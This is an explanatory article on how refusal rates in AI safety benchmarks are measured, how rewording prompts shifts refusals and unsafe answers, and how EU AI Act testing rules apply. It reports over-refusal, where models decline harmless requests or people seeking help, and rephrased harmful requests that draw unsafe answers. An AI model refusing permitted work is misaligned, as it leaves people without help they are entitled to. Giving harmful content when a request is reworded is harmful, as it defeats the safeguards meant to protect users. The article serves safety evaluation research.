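# Refusal rates in AI safety tests, rephrased prompts and the EU AI Act

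## What does a refusal rate measure?

A refusal rate is the share of test requests that an AI model declines to fulfil. The models are large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude and write answers to users' requests, or "prompts". Some users ask for help with fraud, weapons or self-harm, so developers train their models to refuse such requests. They check the training by sending the model a batch of harmful requests and counting the refusals. Buyers and policymakers use refusal rates to compare models, and the rates matter more now that the EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable models to test them.

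Most of these tests use a static benchmark, which is a fixed list of prompts, each normally used in one wording. Every model receives the same list, so scores can be compared between models and between versions of one model. The scores also depend on the wording that the prompt writers happened to choose.

### From a list of hazards to a percentage

AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, is a good example because its makers documented it closely. They first chose 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, indiscriminate weapons, suicide, defamation, privacy and unqualified medical or legal advice (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILuminate*, 2025). For each category, a written standard separates acceptable from unacceptable answers. An answer on violent crime, for instance, may describe the subject and give information about it, but may not enable, encourage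 or endorse a crime.

MLCommons hired three suppliers, who wrote a practice set and an official set of 12,000 prompts each, with 1,000 prompts in each of 12 categories. Developers can use the practice set for their own testing. MLCommons keeps the official set secret so that nobody can train a model on the test questions. The suppliers wrote for two imagined users with bad or self-destructive aims. The "naive" user asks outright, while the "knowledgeable" user knows a little about AI safety and supplies a misleading context. Neither is an expert attacker, and none of the prompts comes from a real conversation. MLCommons has released a tenth of the practice set as a demonstration set, with 1,200 prompts over the same 12 categories. Later studies of rewording have started from this demonstration set.

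Running the test is simple by comparison. The tester sends each prompt by itself and records one answer, with no follow-up. A judge (in this case a group of AI models) labels the answer as violating the standard or not. The score *S* is then a plain percentage:

*S* = (number of violating answers ÷ number of answers) × 100

AILuminate grades a model mostly by comparing its share of violating answers with a reference score. To set the reference, MLCommons takes the two best-scoring systems among small models with openly available weights and uses the worse of their two results. If the reference is 4%, a model with 3% violating answers has a ratio of 0.75 and earns a "Good", the grade for anything between half and one and a half times the reference. A "Good" therefore describes how a model compares with its contemporaries. Only the top grade, "Excellent", requires an absolute figure, at most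 0.1% violating answers. MLCommons also states in its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* that a good grade does not mean a system is free of risk.

MLCommons' pages give different version numbers for the AILuminate safety benchmark. Version 1.1 added French in February 2025, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025), and MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* uses that number. In mid-2026, however, MLCommons' overview page still called the benchmark v1.0. The page listed over 24,000 prompts per language, with English and French available and Chinese and Hindi in development. It also describes a separate draft benchmark, Jailbreak v0.5, which measures how much a model's safety drops when someone deliberately tries to get around its safeguards.

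### Refusals, unsafe answers and over-refusals

AILuminate's score counts violating answers, not refusals. A model could earn an "Excellent" without refusing a single request, provided its answers stayed within the standard. A good deal of confusion about refusal rates comes from treating these two measures as the same.

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) sorts answers into three categories: refusal, safe compliance (the model helps, and the help is harmless) and unsafe compliance (the model produces harmful content). For a set of harmful requests, *r*, *c* and *u* are the shares of answers in these categories, so *r* + *c* + *u* = 1. The refusal rate is *r*. The unsafe-answer rate is *u*, the share of harmful requests that the model answers with usable harmful content. Many papers call it the attack success rate (ASR). It equals 100% minus the refusal rate only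 if the model never complies safely (*c* = 0).

Two invented models show how far apart the numbers can drift. Each receives the same 1,200 harmful prompts.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 1,080 (90%) | 720 (60%) |
| Harmless answers | 0 (0%) | 468 (39%) |
| Unsafe answers | 120 (10%) | 12 (1%) |

By refusal rate, model A looks much the safer of the two. It also gives ten times as many unsafe answers.

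OpenAI has deliberately trained models to behave more like Model B. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a method that the company used for GPT-5. Older training taught the model to either comply or refuse based on the request. The newer method bases the reward on the answer, and the model learns to choose between answering in full, giving general guidance without operational detail, and declining with a reason and a better alternative. A question about how car thieves work, for example, may get a broad overview of commonly known methods. During training, each answer gets a reward of *h* × *s*, where *h* scores helpfulness and *s* scores safety, both between 0 and 1. Because the scores are multiplied, a helpful but dangerous answer gets nothing, and a curt refusal gets little even though it is perfectly safe. If the method works as intended,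 it lowers the refusal rate without raising the unsafe-answer rate. A drop in refusals from one model generation to the next is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the newer model is less safe.

Not every refusal is a good outcome. *Risk and Refusal*, a 2026 paper on how models respond to people with suicidal thoughts, points out that messages from these people typically express distress and do not ask for help with self-harm. The paper therefore distinguishes refusing harmful assistance from refusing to engage with a person who is seeking help, but a refusal rate counts both the same way.

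Then there is over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request. A programmer who asks how to kill a process on a computer has a right to an answer, and a model that balks at the word "kill" has over-refused. Measuring this takes a different list, made up of harmless requests, some of which look dangerous on the surface. Al Hasan and Biswas write the two error rates as conditional probabilities:

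over-refusal rate = P(refusal | harmless request)

harmful-compliance rate = P(unsafe answer | harmful request)

The second of these is another name for the unsafe-answer rate. The two formulas have different denominators, so neither rate can be calculated from the other. A model that declined every request would have a 100% refusal rate on harmful requests and an unsafe-answer rate of zero. It would also be useless, but only the over-refusal rate would show that.

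The large developers largely account for this. OpenAI, in an addendum to its GPT-5 documentation, used a main metric called "not_unsafe", which checks that an answer contains nothing its policies disallow, whether or not the model refused. Anthropic reported two rates for Claude Opus 5, a harmless-response rate for harmful requests and an over-refusal rate for benign ones. Outside such documents, people still tend to call any of these figures a "refusal rate", so readers should first check which one is meant.

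### The judge

The judge is the model or person that labels each answer as a refusal, safe or unsafe. The choice of judge partly determines the score.

The simplest judge is a program that searches for stock phrases such as "I can't help with that". It often misclassifies answers that refuse in part, or that open with a warning and then comply. Most current studies therefore use a language model as the judge, sometimes with people checking a sample. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) ask their judge two questions about every answer: did the model decline or deflect, and did it provide usable harmful content? An answer that apologises and then gives harmful help can get a yes to both, while a harmless answer that doesn't refuse gets a no to both. A single safe-or-unsafe label would not distinguish that harmless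 answer from a refusal.

Measuring refusals of harmful and harmless requests can require different judges. *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, a 2026 paper on how training methods shape refusals, uses LlamaGuard-3, a model built to detect harmful text, for harmful requests. LlamaGuard-3 would miss over-refusals, because a refusal of a harmless request contains nothing harmful and would correctly be labeled "safe". For over-refusal, the paper instead uses phrase matching, though it acknowledges that its list of phrases is incomplete.

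AILuminate's judge is more elaborate. MLCommons fine-tuned several models on answers labelled by a majority vote of three human raters, then combined the models' outputs. It keeps the exact recipe secret because a developer who had it could filter a product's answers through the judge and get a perfect score even if the product wasn't perfectly safe. The designers accepted many false alarms in order to miss as few unsafe answers as possible. Ghosh and colleagues consider errors by the judge the largest source of uncertainty they have observed in the scores. False alarms do limited damage to most grades, because they also affect the reference systems' scores. But comparison with the reference systems doesn't protect the absolute percentage or the 0.1% threshold for an "Excellent".

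Some answers are hard for any automatic judge to assess. MLCommons (2026) plans to send ambiguous or culturally delicate prompts to qualified human reviewers because, it says, these often test the boundaries that matter most.

### One request, one wording

A benchmark might include the harmless request "How do I get a red wine stain out of a wool carpet?" The wording it publishes is the original wording, which some papers call the canonical prompt. A paraphrase rewords the request but keeps its meaning and adds no new task or disguise, as in "What will remove red wine from a carpet made of wool?" A restyling moves the request into a markedly different genre or register, and sometimes adds a task. For example, the carpet question could become a mock-Victorian letter in which a butler confesses to the spill, asks for a remedy and requests the reply in verse.

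Paraphrasing and restyling a prompt test different things. People paraphrase without meaning to because no two of them phrase a question alike, but hardly anyone writes in the voice of a character by accident. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) restyles AILuminate prompts, keeping the goal and the hazard category but moving the request into literary or scholarly forms that carry a task of their own. Other rewordings are harder to classify. Zhou and colleagues include translation into Chinese, sentences that mix Chinese and English, and indirect or hypothetical questions alongside plain paraphrase.

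Any such comparison depends on intent preservation, meaning that the reworded request still asks for the same thing. Without the word "wool", the carpet question becomes a different question, since a cleaner that is fine on nylon may ruin wool. Similarly, if rewording a harmful request removes the detail that made it dangerous, answering it is not a safety failure.

Benchmark designers have a good reason to stick to one wording per request. With room for 12,000 prompts, a new request probably adds more coverage than a tenth version of an old one. AILuminate's suppliers could derive several prompts from one seed idea only if the results were not essentially the same prompt, and Ghosh and colleagues list padding a benchmark with slightly changed prompts among the ways it can go wrong. Over thousands of prompts, the effects of lucky and unlucky wordings plausibly cancel out in the average, provided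 the suppliers' phrasing resembles the way users write, which is hard to know when no real user wrote any of it. But if a rewording turned fifty refusals into unsafe answers and fifty unsafe answers into refusals, the refusal rate would stay the same even though different requests would now get unsafe answers.

MLCommons plans to replace prompts that no longer distinguish good models from bad ones with new prompts from a reserve. This should help against models that have memorised the test, but if each new request is tested in only one wording, the results still won't show whether a model would refuse the same request when rephrased.

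The score is passed on without this context. Ghosh and colleagues designed the overall grade to help non-specialists make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to release a system or buy it. MLCommons warns that its prompts are a selection from an infinite space of possible prompts, so test outcomes may vary considerably from actual behaviour. Still, Zhou and colleagues describe a benchmark's result as "a number we treat as a property of the model". Strictly, it is a property of the model, the list of prompts and the judge together. Treating it as a fact about the model alone assumes that the model would refuse much the same requests if they were reworded, and that its eventual users will get the same refusals.

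## What testing does the EU AI Act require, and when?

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) has two sets of testing rules that bear on refusals. One applies to high-risk AI systems, which are finished products for sensitive uses such as screening job applicants. The other applies to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, which are the most capable models behind chatbots and many other products. If a company builds a recruitment tool on another developer's model, the company is responsible for testing the tool and the developer for testing the model.

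The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The duties for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Neither set of rules requires a minimum refusal rate.

### High-risk systems

An AI system can count as high-risk under the Act for either of two reasons. The first is that it has a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as in education, employment, credit scoring or law enforcement. The second is that it falls under the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices and lifts. This mainly applies to AI used as a safety component in a product that needs an outside safety check.

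Article 9 makes testing part of risk management by the provider, the company that develops a system or model and puts it on the market under its own name. The provider may test at any stage of development, in the laboratory or in real-world conditions, but must test before release. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, testing must ensure that systems "perform consistently for their intended purpose". The provider must measure the results against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", so it has to choose its measure and pass mark before it sees the results.

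The Act doesn't specify what form a probabilistic threshold should take. Suppose a provider sells software that sorts emergency patients by urgency. It might decide in advance that the software must miss fewer than 2% of urgent cases, and that the test must show this with 95% confidence. If the true miss rate were 2%, the chance of no misses in *n* urgent test cases would be 0.98ⁿ, which drops below 5% once *n* reaches 149. Testing 149 urgent cases without a miss would therefore meet the threshold, provided the cases are independent of one another and resemble the patients the software will sort in use. The provider chooses both the 2% and the 95%, and the Act requires only that they suit the system's purpose. A company with a product built on a language model could likewise choose a refusal rate as one of its metrics, but Article 9 doesn't require it to.

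Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". This duty therefore continues after the pre-release test. In the instructions for use, the provider must also state the system's accuracy levels and the metrics used to measure them.

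Article 15 does not specify how to measure any of this. It requires the Commission to work with specialist measurement bodies to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) see a gap between the legal terms and machine-learning research on the same subjects. They offer their legal analysis as groundwork for those benchmarks and for the technical standards that will accompany the Act. Until such standards exist, providers must largely interpret "appropriate" for themselves.

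These duties were postponed mainly because the standards were late. Most of the duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force. It moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Lawmakers also cited late guidance and the delay in setting up national authorities. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start will fall under them only if its design later changes significantly, but providers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any event.

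The Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 9 and 15, but it allows the Commission to limit how far they apply to Annex I products where other EU safety law already gives equivalent protection.

One part of the Omnibus already applies and deals more directly with refusals. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 of the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for this purpose, as well as systems for which such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and which lack adequate safeguards to "reliably prevent" it. In a recital (an introductory passage that explains a law's purpose), the European Parliament and Council list refusal training as one possible safeguard and say that safeguards should take account of foreseeable attempts to get around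 them. The law still gives no percentage, but safeguards must prevent the output demonstrably or make it sufficiently unlikely.

### General-purpose models with systemic risk

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in the systemic-risk category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through products that use the model.

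Article 55(1)(a), the core testing duty, requires the provider to evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave so that the provider can identify and reduce systemic risks. The provider must document this testing.

Unlike the high-risk rules, the provision does not require thresholds fixed in advance or consistent performance. It also doesn't set a date for the tests. Recital 114 mentions evaluation, in particular before a model first goes on the market, and continuous assessment of risks after that.

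Annex XI lists what the provider must record in its technical documentation, which the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, can request. For a model with systemic risk, the provider must describe in detail its evaluation strategies and their results, including the criteria, the metrics and the method for identifying limitations. Where applicable, it must also describe internal or external adversarial testing and adaptations to the model such as alignment and fine-tuning, the stage at which developers usually train a model to refuse. A provider that relied on a refusal rate would have to explain how it arrived at the figure. The annex does not prescribe a metric, so the provider could report an unsafe-answer rate instead.

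### What providers do before release

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains most of the practical detail. Its Safety and Security chapter deals with systemic risk, and Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the working groups named in it. Providers that sign the Code can use it to demonstrate compliance with Article 55, though following it is not conclusive proof. Signing is voluntary, but providers that don't sign have to show compliance by other means.

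A signatory first writes a framework explaining how it will assess risks and which risks it will accept. It must confirm this document at least two weeks before releasing a model, so some criteria exist before the launch decision. During development, the signatory runs lighter tests, which may be automated, at trigger points it chooses, such as a given amount of training. It must carry out a full risk assessment before release.

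That assessment must cover four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. The provider must also look for other risks, using a list of examples that includes public mental health, privacy and illegal or hateful content. AILuminate's 12 hazard categories only partly overlap with these. They include defamation and unqualified legal advice, which are unlikely to amount to systemic risks, and the benchmark's single prompts can't show whether humans could lose control of a model. A general refusal benchmark would therefore cover only a fraction of what the Code requires.

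Measure 3.2 of the Code requires evaluations to be at least state of the art and to suit both the model and the risk. The Code's examples of methods include benchmarks, question-and-answer sets, adversarial testing, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. Providers may therefore use a static benchmark, but they must also do open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour.

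Much of this work assesses what a model can do, and refusals can make a model look less capable than it is. Appendix 3, which sets quality standards for the evaluations, provides for engineers to fix such refusals. Measure 5.1 gives training a model to refuse certain requests as one example of a safety mitigation, and requires mitigations to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". Evaluators may therefore try to remove a model's refusals in one test and check how robust those refusals are in another.

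The provider then estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. Under the Code, these estimates may be numbers, such as a probability, or ratings in words, such as "moderate".

Under Measure 4.1, the provider uses the estimate to decide whether the risk is acceptable. For each compulsory risk, the provider must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. The tiers depend mainly on capabilities, such as whether a model can give a beginner substantial help with a weapon, but the provider may also include the model's tendencies or other metrics. The provider must also explain why a model within its chosen limits is acceptably safe.

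The decision has to include a safety margin for tests that failed to bring out everything the model can do, capabilities that improve after the test, and safeguards that users get around. For example, a provider whose tests suggest that its safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests might make its decision as though they stopped only 90%. The Code has no formula for the margin, but requires it to be "appropriate for the systemic risk", and the provider has to give details of it.

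Under Measure 4.2, the provider may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take steps such as withholding or restricting the model, and it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The provider makes this decision itself, as the Code does not require the AI Office to approve a model before release.

What the AI Office does get is the Model Report. Several of its contents bear on refusals:

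- the topics on which the provider intends the model to refuse
- the reasons why the provider considers the risks acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold
- all evaluation results that matter for understanding the risks, with an account of how the provider ran and scored each test
- at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks

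The samples let an official read some of the prompts and answers behind a percentage, but five are few enough that the official could easily miss labelling errors. If a judge mislabelled one answer in twenty, a random sample of five would contain no mislabelled answer about 77% of the time (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77).

The AI Office must have access to the report by the time the model goes on the market. Providers that the Office considers to be acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days later if they supply an interim version without delay. The interim version must give the reasons for going ahead but need not include the full evaluation results, so a model can be in public use for about three weeks before the Office sees those results. Providers publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive details.

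### What continues after release

Measure 3.5 of the Code of Practice requires providers to monitor a model's capabilities, tendencies and effects for as long as it is on the market. A provider that runs its own chatbot must also monitor the model within it. The Code suggests eleven methods, including user feedback, rewards for people who report flaws, and privacy-preserving analysis of what users type and what the model answers. That analysis could show how often a model refuses real requests, but the Code gives it only as an example and does not require providers to calculate a refusal rate from real use.

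The provider must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable released version and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe to an earlier one under Appendix 2. The provider may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules for responsible testing, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days.

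Under Measure 7.6, the Model Report needs an update when the provider has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. Examples include a serious incident, a material change in how people use the model, and further training that changes its behaviour. Another example is evidence that materially undermines the external validity of the earlier evaluations, meaning how well their results represent the model's behaviour outside the test. A convincing study showing that a model's refusals fail in ordinary use could plausibly qualify if the provider's case for release had relied on those refusals.

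When the provider deliberately changes the model, it must finish the reassessment and the report update before the new version goes on the market. When something else triggers the reassessment, it has "a reasonable amount of time". The provider must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions, such as when nothing relevant about the model has changed. It needn't repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate, so a refusal test from before the launch may remain valid for some time.

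| Step in the Code | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations (Measure 3.2) | Lighter tests during development, then a full round | Lighter tests continue; a full reassessment accompanies each required update |
| Decision on acceptable risk (4.1 and 4.2) | The provider must find the risks acceptable | The provider decides again after each full reassessment |
| Model Report (7.1 to 7.5 and 7.7) | The AI Office gets access by release | With an interim report, the full version may follow within 15 business days |
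| Monitoring (3.5) | | Continues until the model leaves the market |
| Report updates (7.6) | | As the need arises, and at least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions |

The Code sets many deadlines and minimum quantities, but no minimum refusal rate or maximum unsafe-answer rate. Articles 9, 15 and 55 and Annex XI don't set one either. Providers can therefore meet the same rules with different metrics and pass marks. A figure of, say, 98% in a Model Report has no legal meaning by itself and matters only as part of the provider's argument that the risks are acceptable.

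### Enforcement so far

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. Through the AI Office, it can demand documents, run evaluations and request access to models, and it can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. For models on the market before August 2025, full enforcement starts in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

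Article 92 is the power most relevant to refusal rates because it lets the AI Office test a model itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Office may do this to check whether a provider complies with the Act, if the information the provider has supplied is insufficient. It may also test a model to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It must first consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing.

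The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details. It took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page. The Commission can ask for anything from ordinary access through a programming interface to the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the same access as the provider's own employees. It can set minimum connection speeds, which would matter in a test with many thousands of prompts. It can also make the provider switch off logging of the Commission's activity. Evaluators could then use prompts that the provider never sees and cannot train on, much as MLCommons keeps its official prompts secret.

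In urgent cases, the European Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It needs prima facie evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage, for example to health. Since the rules set no required refusal rate, a low rate would hardly be enough on its own. The Commission would have to connect it to a duty, for instance by showing that a provider's evaluations fell short of the state of the art.

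The AI Office took its first formal step on 24 August 2026, when it sent requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about Article 55. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026), Mätzler writes that the Office has moved from a very cooperative approach to expecting providers to have their documents ready. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, so the account is first-hand but comes from the companies' side. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

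The AI Office has few people for this work. Stan put the evaluation unit at 36 staff a few days before the powers began. The Digital Omnibus amended the Act to say that the AI Office must receive adequate resources, but left the amount to the EU's budget procedure. A unit of that size can probably test a few models closely, but for the rest it will have to rely mostly on providers' reports of their own tests.

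## How much do refusals change under ordinary paraphrase?

A refusal rate in a Model Report supports a provider's case for release only if the model would refuse much the same requests when users phrase them differently. Ordinary rewording usually changes the average refusal rate by only a few percentage points, but it can change the outcome for many individual requests.

### One set of requests in five wordings

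Zhou and colleagues measured both effects in the same experiment. They took 370 harmful requests from two public benchmarks, HarmBench and AdvBench. Physical harm, cyber-abuse and fraud had 100 requests each, and violent wrongdoing had 70. They tested each request in its original wording and in four other versions: a plain English paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of Chinese and English, and an indirect or hypothetical question.

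Five models received the resulting 1,850 prompts in identical wording: OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Earlier studies often had the tested model translate or rephrase the request, so a model could fail to produce a harmful answer simply because it was bad at rewording.

The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each word, to zero. They capped answers at 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), or a little under 200 English words.

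Averaged over the five models, the results look reassuring:

| Wording | Refusal rate | Unsafe-answer rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.7% | 12.4% |
| Plain paraphrase | 80.9% | 11.1% |
| Chinese translation | 75.2% | 12.5% |
| Mixed Chinese and English | 79.5% | 10.5% |
| Indirect question | 78.2% | 7.9% |

Plain paraphrase changed each model's refusal rate by at most 2.4 points. Zhou and colleagues compared four rewordings with the original wording in five models and ran a McNemar test on the unsafe answers in each of the 20 comparisons. This test ignores requests that got the same label in both wordings and checks whether the rest changed mainly in one direction. After correction for multiple tests, six differences were significant. Five were drops in unsafe answers, and the sixth was a net rise of 5.9 points in GPT-4o-mini under Chinese translation, where 24 answers became unsafe and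 2 became safe.

The other 14 comparisons can't rule out an effect from rewording. In the median comparison only 26 labels changed, and with so few the test can reliably detect only a split of about 78 to 22 or more uneven. Still, those 26 labels are 7% of the 370 requests, which is a lot for a rewording that may leave the average almost unchanged.

### What the averages hide

The any-wording failure rate is the share of requests that get an unsafe answer in at least one of the tested wordings. It was well above the rate for the original wording in all five models:

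| Model | Unsafe in the original wording | Unsafe in the worst single wording | Unsafe in any of the five | Safe in the original, unsafe in another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 13.5% | 16.8% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 12.4% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 15.1% | 20.5% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.9% | 27.8% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 20.0% | 25.1% | 6.2% |

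The main finding, in the last column, is that for 5% to 13% of the 370 requests, a test using only the original wording would have recorded a safe answer even though another wording drew an unsafe one. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the original wording drew unsafe answers to 55 requests, and the four rewordings drew them for another 48. The percentages and the 48 pool all four rewordings, so plain paraphrase accounts for only part of them.

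An any-wording rate can never be lower than the rate for the worst single wording, and adding wordings can never lower it, so it is not very surprising that it exceeded the worst wording's rate in every model. The size of the gap is more informative, and it ranged from 3.3 percentage points in GPT-4o-mini to 12.9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro. If GPT-4o's failures in the five wordings had been independent, about 26% of requests would have failed at least once, but only 12.4% did, so some requests evidently tend to fail in several wordings.

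Zhou and colleagues also calculated how many of these failures a smaller test would have found. On average, one wording picked at random found 53% of the requests that failed under at least one of the five wordings. Two wordings found 73%, three found 85% and four found 93%. The figure for a single wording ranged from 37% in Gemini 2.5 Pro to 68% in Gemini 2.5 Flash. A sixth wording might well have exposed more failures, so these percentages don't show how many wordings a test should use.

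Refusals varied even more than unsafe answers did. For 15% to 18% of the requests, the two GPT models refused some wordings but not others. The share was 23.5% for DeepSeek-V3, 29.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 38.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Fewer refusals, fewer unsafe answers

Much of that variation was harmless. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 71.4% of the requests in the original English and 58.6% in Chinese, but its unsafe-answer rate also fell, from 14.9% to 7.8%. Refusal rates alone would have made the model look less safe in Chinese.

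In numbers of requests, refusals fell from 264 to 217 and unsafe answers from 55 to 29. That leaves at least 51 answers in English, and at least 124 in Chinese, that were neither refusals nor unsafe. (The true numbers may be higher because the judge could mark one answer as both.)

This growth in the middle category has several possible explanations. The model may have given more general or harmless help in Chinese, which would be a real safety gain. The translation may have softened some requests, making a harmless answer the natural one. Or the 256-token cap may have cut off some long answers before they reached anything harmful, in which case part of the improvement is an artefact of the test. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the cap may hide some unsafe content.

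GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate also fell in Chinese, from 89.2% to 80.8%, but unlike the previous model, it gave more unsafe answers, up from 7.6% to 13.5%. The rate of unsafe answers can also change when the refusal rate barely changes. Under plain paraphrase, DeepSeek-V3's refusal rate rose by 1.6 points, while its unsafe-answer rate fell by 5.1 points.

### Could the flips be errors?

Zhou and colleagues checked three explanations, other than the model's sensitivity to wording, for why a request might seem to flip between refusal and compliance. The judge might have mislabeled an answer, the rewording might have changed the request, or the model might have given a different answer by chance.

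Their judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, from Anthropic, a company with no model among the five. A person labelled 185 of the answers without seeing the judge's labels, and GPT-4o labelled 250 as a second judge. The researchers compared the labels using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The two judge models agreed on 95.2% of answers about whether the content was unsafe. However, one marked only 21 of the 250 answers as unsafe and the other 19, so random labelling at those rates would produce agreement on about 85%. Kappa is therefore (0.952 − 0.853) ÷ (1 − 0.853), or about 0.67. Both models must have marked the same 14 answers as unsafe, while only one of them marked another 12. The overall percentages are probably about right, but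 the label on any single answer is less certain.

Agreement with the human annotator was better, at 0.86 for unsafe content and 0.91 for refusals. For unsafe content, it was 0.92 in English, 0.82 in Chinese and 0.81 in the mixed language, so the judge was not much worse in Chinese. This comparison used only one annotator and a small sample.

The judge also checked whether each rewording still asked for the same thing, and found that 92% to 94% of the paraphrases, translations and mixed-language versions did, but only 82.4% of the indirect questions. Some indirect questions had become milder, more abstract requests, which helps explain why this type drew the fewest unsafe answers. When the researchers dropped rewordings that had lost the original intent, the any-wording rate fell from 27.8% to 25.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and stayed the same for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. Changes in meaning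 therefore explain little of the result, unless the judge missed them. The same model scored both intent and safety, so a second judge for intent would have made this check stronger.

The researchers sent each original request five times to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 to measure how often the safety label changes when the prompt stays the same. None of the 370 requests that had been safe became unsafe on a repeat run in either model, even though 98% of DeepSeek-V3's repeat answers differed in wording. Allowing for sampling error, the true rate of such changes is probably no higher than 1%. Rewording had turned 9.2% of requests from safe to unsafe in GPT-4o-mini and 6.2% in DeepSeek-V3, so chance is a poor explanation for those results.

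This is the strongest evidence in the study, but it covers only two of the five models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had by far the largest gap, is not one of them. The evidence also applies only at temperature zero. At higher temperatures, randomness in the answers would presumably add to the variation.

Three of the four rewordings came from the same machine-translation tool, so they may share its quirks. But the effect doesn't depend entirely on that tool. The indirect questions, which a language model wrote, by themselves exposed a further 1.1% to 4.6% of requests in the three models for which Zhou and colleagues give the figure. It's unclear how far the result extends, because the experiment covers only English and Chinese, each test was a single message with no surrounding conversation, and all five models date from 2024 or 2025.

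### Harmless requests flip too

Zhou and colleagues repeated the procedure with the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, an over-refusal benchmark. Each GPT model answered the original wording but refused at least one rewording for 6% of the prompts. The figure was 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 14% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 18% for DeepSeek-V3.

Responses to 5% to 13% of harmful requests became unsafe, so the two effects are of similar size. This suggests that the models are generally inconsistent near the line between answering and refusing, and that rewording doesn't simply weaken their safeguards. The comparison is rough because the harmless and harmful prompts cover different topics and the repeat runs used only harmful ones.

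Replacing a single word can change whether a model refuses a prompt. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) started with harmless prompts that a model refused and replaced one word with a synonym that had no association with harm. Refusals of these prompts fell by 3 to 28 points across eight open models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Replacing an unimportant word instead changed refusals by at most 2 points, which rules out the possibility that any small edit, or a second attempt, would have had the same effect. The researchers selected both the prompts and the words for their likely effect, so 28 points is closer to a worst case than to what users would see when they happen to pick a different synonym.

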